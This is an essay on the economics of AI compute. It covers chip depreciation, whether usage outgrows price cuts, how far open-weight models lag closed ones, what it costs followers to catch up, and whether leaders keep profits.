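Cheaper new chips also cause moral depreciation, a loss of value for owners of older chips. Marx listed it among the influences that counteract the fall in the rate of profit, because the same surplus is then divided by a smaller capital.

*Capital III, Chapter 6* (2015), part of the same online commentary, argues that the loss matters mainly if the owner has to sell the equipment or borrowed to buy it. It notes that Marx cited the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, who described makers abandoning half-built machines because better ones had already appeared.

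The investor Michael Burry raised a modern version of the problem in November 2025, when he accused the big technology companies of inflating profits by writing off AI equipment too slowly. In his view, the equipment stays useful for two or three years, while the companies assumed up to six. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its customers write chips off over four to six years because the chips stay in use that long.

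The assumed life of the chips makes a large difference to depreciation when spending is growing. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of chips in the first year, $17 billion in the second and $28.9 billion in the third. Its depreciation in the third year is $9.3 billion if it assumes the chips last six years and $18.6 billion if it assumes three.

Marx's theory offers a way to judge between them. If a machine is worth only what it would cost to reproduce now, a chip's value should fall as fast as the price of equivalent new computing power. The table applies both estimates of that price to a $30,000 chip. It ignores wear and the old chip's higher electricity use, which would lower its value further.

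| Years after purchase | Book value, six-year life | Book value, three-year life | New compute gets 23% cheaper a year | New compute gets 32% cheaper a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25,000 | $20,000 | $23,100 | $20,400 |
| 2 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $17,800 | $13,900 |
| 3 | $15,000 | $0 | $13,700 | $9,400 |
| 4 | $10,000 | $0 | $10,500 | $6,400 |

If compute gets 23% cheaper a year, depreciating chips over six years is about right. If it gets 32% cheaper, the companies' books overstate the value of their chips by half or more after three years, but depreciating them over three years would understate it. Burry seems to have been right about the direction of the error, at least if prices fall at the faster rate, but to have exaggerated its size.

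The rents of 2026 are clearer evidence against him. Four years after its release, an H100 rented around the clock at $2.95 an hour brings in almost $26,000 a year before running costs. An owner who had written it off over three years would earn that from an asset with no book value. Ornn made the same point in September, noting that a standard depreciation model would predict a falling rent.

Two things limit that evidence. First, the H100's rent fell from $8 in 2023 to $2.95 in late 2026, or about 28% a year. That is close to the fall in the price of new compute, so the rise in 2026 may only have reversed an earlier drop that went too far. Second, scarcity is supporting current rents. If chip supply catches up with demand in 2027 or 2028, the losses Burry described could still occur.

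Landlords that borrow to buy chips are the most exposed to falling prices. Suppose a landlord borrows $24,000 towards the $30,000 chip and repays it in equal yearly parts over five years. After two years it owes $14,400. If the price of new compute has fallen 32% a year, the chip is worth $13,900, so selling it wouldn't repay the debt.

Developers that rent on short contracts avoid such losses, but if rents fall, a company committed to a fixed price for ten years is in much the same position as one that bought the chips. Anthropic has $900 billion of commitments, though not all at fixed prices, and Axios quotes Dario Amodei as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute.

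### Does usage grow faster than prices fall?

The English economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Axios applies the idea to AI, arguing that compute is getting cheaper but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising.

If the price of compute halves, spending on it rises only if usage more than doubles. Economists call the responsiveness of usage to price the **price elasticity of demand**, and a price cut raises spending when this elasticity is above 1.

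Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Sacra's profile of the company. Revenue still rose 47%, from $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion. If the estimate values third-quarter usage at second-quarter prices, that usage would have brought in about $17.56 billion without the cuts, 52% more than second-quarter revenue. The cuts therefore lowered the average price by only about 3.4%.

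Usage grew much faster than prices fell, but the price cuts can't have caused most of the growth. If a 3.4% price cut had caused all of it, the price elasticity would be about 12, which is implausibly high. New customers, better models and agents that work for hours at a time are more likely causes. Anthropic's figures show that spending on AI is rising despite lower prices, which is weaker than Jevons's claim that spending rises because prices fall.

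A 3.4% cut also looks small beside the 47% quarterly fall that Roodman and Bye found. They followed the cheapest model that could do a fixed task, while Anthropic's customers tend to move to better models as they appear. Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $10 per million tokens of output, Opus 5.5 at $20 and Fable 5.1 at $50, so a customer who moves from Opus to Fable pays 2.5 times as much for each output token. For a business that uses AI, the fall in the price of a fixed capability lowers *c* only if the business is content with that capability.

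Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute expense fell from 2.08 in the second quarter to 1.72 in the third, mainly because it had to rent a lot of expensive short-term compute. It was charging slightly less for its product while paying more for compute, its main input, which is the opposite of what Marx's counteracting influence requires.

Epoch AI's estimates suggest that compute was scarce because demand outgrew capacity. The number of tokens that AI companies process has been growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them with a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold. More efficient models can close part of this gap, and the remaining shortfall should push prices up. Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which improve quickly enough that these users may not notice the change. The estimates are very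 uncertain because the token counts don't distinguish a large model's output from a small one's.

Spending can't keep growing at this rate for long. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Three more years of 70% growth would take it to $4.9 trillion, more than 4% of today's world output. If spending levelled off while chips kept getting cheaper by a quarter to a third a year, companies could still buy 1.3 to 1.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before. The chips they bought during the boom would lose value at about the same rate, so *k* could fall even as each worker had more computing power to use.

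## Does cheaper compute let smaller firms catch up?

Cheaper compute helps smaller firms reach the level the leaders held a few months earlier, but it hasn't let them overtake the leaders. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model, which customers can use only through its owner's service. The revenue gap is much larger. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI companies, which make most of the strongest open-weight models, earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

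### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, study what happens when training a model of a given quality gets cheaper. Better chips provide more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms need fewer operations. If *i* is the money a firm invests, *h* converts money into operations and *a* converts operations into performance *p*, then

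*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Improvements in *h* and *a* multiply each other. Training a program to label photographs from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Cheaper compute has two effects. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance costs less, so more firms can reach it. The **performance effect** is that a given budget buys more performance, so every firm improves, including the leader.

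Suppose the leading firm starts by spending $1 billion on one unit of effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms). Each year, the cost of a unit halves and the firm's budget quadruples, as Anthropic's compute spending has.

| Year | Cost of one unit | Leader's budget | Leader's compute | Cost of matching last year's leader | Compute that $1 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1bn | $1bn | 1 | – | 1 |
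| 1 | $0.5bn | $4bn | 8 | $0.5bn | 2 |
| 2 | $0.25bn | $16bn | 64 | $2bn | 4 |
| 3 | $0.125bn | $64bn | 512 | $8bn | 8 |

A rival can match the year 0 model for $500 million in year 1 and for $125 million in year 3. Matching the leader's newest model costs $4 billion in year 1 and $64 billion in year 3. A rival that stays one year behind pays half of what the leader paid for the same model, but its costs still quadruple every year because the leader's spending does.

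A firm that spends a steady $1 billion a year therefore falls further behind each year. It reaches the leader's year 1 compute in year 3, two years late, and the leader's year 2 compute in year 6, four years late. A firm whose budget grows as fast as the leader's stays a constant time behind. If its budget is 1/*n* of the leader's, the lag is ln *n*/ln 8 years, which is 4 months for half the budget and 13 months for a tenth.

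The example leaves out several factors that Pilz and colleagues discuss. Leaders widen the gap by keeping their best algorithms secret, and some also design their own chips. The gap narrows when a developer publishes a model's weights, because other firms can then use a model they didn't train. Latecomers can also catch up on tasks where there is little room left to improve. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add almost no value.

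### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts back from each open-weight model to the day a closed model first reached the same score on a general index. Epoch AI does much the same with its own index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated how far one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, lagged behind the leading American models.

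| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best open-weight model (Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
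| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4, general capability | About 8 months |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because of method. Epoch AI gets four months by counting an open-weight model as caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher.

The shorter estimates probably understate the lag. Developers can train their models to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers do more of this. A post called *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Closed developers also hold back some of their strongest models.

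The gap can be large in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. But the testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers might not benefit from that lead.

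It isn't clear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and slightly longer in early 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measures the lag separately for each new kind of model. Open-weight developers took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and 4.8 and 6 months to match the two models that began the current period of AI agents. The paper describes the catch-up time as halving each period, though the latest fall is between 29% and 44%. By either measure, followers have avoided the growing lag of the firm with a steady budget.

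### What it costs to follow

The best-known figure for a cheap model is the $5.576 million that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model of December 2024. As the programmer Simon Willison noted, that paid for 2.8 million hours of chip time, an eleventh of what Meta had used for Llama 3.1 405B. The sum covers only the final training run, not the research and failed experiments before it. A similar figure of $4.6 million circulated for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, but Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2* quotes the chief executive as saying it wasn't official, because much of the cost is research.

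Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the final training run took 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If DeepSeek was in that range, developing V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million in compute.

Denain and Wu also give a formula for turning training compute into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × share of peak speed achieved) × price of chip time

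Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. If the chips ran at a quarter of their peak speed and cost $2.25 an hour each, the final run cost about $15 million. Denain and Wu's ranges for speed and price give a cost of $7 million to $33 million.

Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 11 times as much compute to train as Kimi K2.5, though it calls the estimate speculative. xAI's Grok 4 took 86 times as much and scored 147. The access effect has evidently been much stronger than the yearly halving in the example, and a larger training run doesn't guarantee a better model.

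Followers also lag less than their budgets suggest. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, about 1/23 of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024. At the example's rates, that implies a lag of 18 months. Even if the cost of a unit fell tenfold each year, the lag would be about 10 months, but Z.ai's GLM-5.1 matched GPT-5 in eight months.

Followers can probably catch up because they don't have to discover everything themselves. The leader's success shows which approach works, ideas spread between companies through staff and rumours, and a follower can train its model on the answers of the leader's model, a method called **distillation**. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude in this way.

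If copying saved followers most of their experiments, final training runs should take a much larger share of their research compute than of leaders'. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's but falls to 12.2% without its video models, and Z.ai's is barely higher than OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

A firm can also skip training and run someone else's open-weight model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so running it takes a lot of hardware. On the newest chips, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the hardware cost at roughly $0.05 to $0.30 per million tokens, depending on the chip and how fast each user gets answers. Moonshot's list price was $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The cost and the prices aren't directly comparable, because the cost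 figure combines input and output tokens and covers only hardware, but the gap suggests that other companies could undercut Moonshot with its own model. Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August 2026. But any host can offer the same model, so in Marx's terms hosts should end up with little more than the general rate of profit.

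### Large firms sell cheap models too

Large firms also benefit from cheaper ways to reach an old capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from March 2026, scored 149 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Kimi K2.5. When CAISI compared it with DeepSeek V4 on seven tests, DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its cheaper line, scored 156 in May, when the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's data had 152.

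OpenAI also set the low price in Roodman and Bye's example of a 725-fold fall, with GPT-5.6 Luna. Leading firms have already paid for the research and can distil their large models into small ones, so a customer content with last year's capability can often buy it from the company that first developed it.

### Do customers switch?

Surveys give different answers because they measure different kinds of switching.

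- Ramp, which sells company payment cards, sees what American businesses pay for. According to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026), 52% of businesses that pay OpenAI or Anthropic pay both, and 43% of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI supplier.
- In Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*, about 4% of business customers cancel OpenAI or Anthropic in a month. If every customer were equally likely to cancel, 39% would do so within a year.
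- Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, found in a 2025 survey of companies building AI products that 11% had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same one.
- a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey of technology chiefs at large companies, reports that switching costs are rising. The firm invests in OpenAI.

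Businesses seem quicker to add a model supplier than to drop one. One reason, according to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), is that a company writes its instructions, safety checks and workflows around one model, and these may work badly with another that scores the same on tests.

Most of this movement is between the leaders. The best evidence of customers moving to cheaper firms comes from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), DeepSeek received more requests there than any other AI company from August 3, ending Google's 51 weeks in first place. Eight of the ten models that processed the most text that month were open-weight.

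OpenRouter's customers are unusually willing to switch, though. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes that its data leaves out large companies with negotiated contracts, which probably switch more slowly. Mozilla's own survey of developers found that half used both open and closed models, but projects with open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Former users of open models complained mainly about the work of running them, and cost mattered little.

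*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that open-weight models can limit the leaders' prices even if no customers switch. Suppose a company could run an open-weight model for $3 million a year, plus $2 million to adapt its software and $4 million in losses from lower quality. A closed supplier can then charge it up to $9 million. If the next open-weight model halves the quality loss, that limit drops to $7 million.

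### Who has entered and left the frontier since 2023?

Entry has been easier than the cost of frontier training would suggest, but newcomers have mostly joined the group just behind the leaders. xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023 and have since released models within months of the best, as have two older companies, Alibaba and Z.ai. Amazon came within six months with Ergo on December 1, 2026. Tunguz also counts Thinking Machines, an American start-up that released a large open-weight model in July.

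At least two companies have stopped competing at the frontier. Inflection AI released its first model in June 2023, and Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff the following March. The Chinese start-up 01.AI had one of the strongest open-weight models of late 2023, then gave up training very large models. xAI has survived only as part of SpaceX.

By this rough count, more firms have entered than left. Yet OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the leading developers in 2023 and still are. At the end of May 2026, all three and Meta had models within five points of the top score on Epoch AI's index, while Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai were eight to nine points below it. This fits Pilz and colleagues' prediction that large investors reach each new capability first.

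### What would keep profits with the leaders?

Leaders could keep most of the profits if buyers pay much more for the newest capability. Their surplus profit would then last about as long as their lead. If a new model costs $10 billion to develop and rivals match it after four months, the developer needs to earn an extra $2.5 billion a month from being ahead to recover the cost before they catch up. That is 44% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The share would be 22% with an eight-month lead and 59% with a three-month lead. Customers' reluctance to rewrite their software gives the leader some extra time.

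Prices suggest that buyers pay more for a leading model. *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, from The Decoder, lists GPT-5.5 at $30 per million output tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, at $3.48. Kimi K3 was much closer to the frontier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) stresses that Moonshot didn't price it as a discount substitute, but it still cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which it beat in one ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Menlo Ventures found that builders often choose the strongest models over cheaper ones. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for their daily work even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their tests.

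*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more usage. Customers used closed models for the valuable tasks and open ones for high volumes of less valuable work. The study compares different models, and the expensive ones are usually better, so it can't show how many customers a leader would lose if a cheaper model became just as good.

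There is also evidence that the premium is under pressure. Open-weight models had gained a lot of OpenRouter's traffic by August, after that study, and Anthropic cut some prices in the third quarter. Tasks that stop benefiting from a better model beyond some point, such as sorting emails, will probably go to the cheapest adequate one. Buyers may keep paying for the best model where a slight advantage over an opponent decides the outcome, as in securities trading, litigation or defending a network against hackers.

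Leaders might also keep the profits if cheaper compute helps them most because they buy the most, but cheaper compute alone doesn't change the ratio of their compute to a smaller firm's. If chips became 30% cheaper, Anthropic would save about $3 billion on a quarter like its last one, and MiniMax, at its 2025 rate of research spending, about $11 million. Each could then buy 43% more compute for the same money, so Anthropic would still have the same multiple of MiniMax's compute. In the example, the gap grows only because the leader's budget grows.

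Size has to bring some further advantage. A leader can spread the cost of training over more customers. If a model becomes useful for a new kind of work only above a certain scale, the largest investors have that market to themselves for a while. Google probably also gets its own chips for less than its customers pay. The top developers' computing power is growing faster than the world's, which should strengthen all these advantages.

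The record so far is mixed. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation while spending less than half as much on compute, and Grok 4's enormous training run did not give it a lasting lead.

Investors don't seem to expect the leaders to keep all the returns. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai was worth $65 billion in July, about 620 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Anthropic's listing price was about 22 times its annualized revenue. To justify its valuation at Anthropic's multiple, Z.ai would have to grow its revenue 28-fold from the 2025 level. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that rate the growth would take nearly five years.
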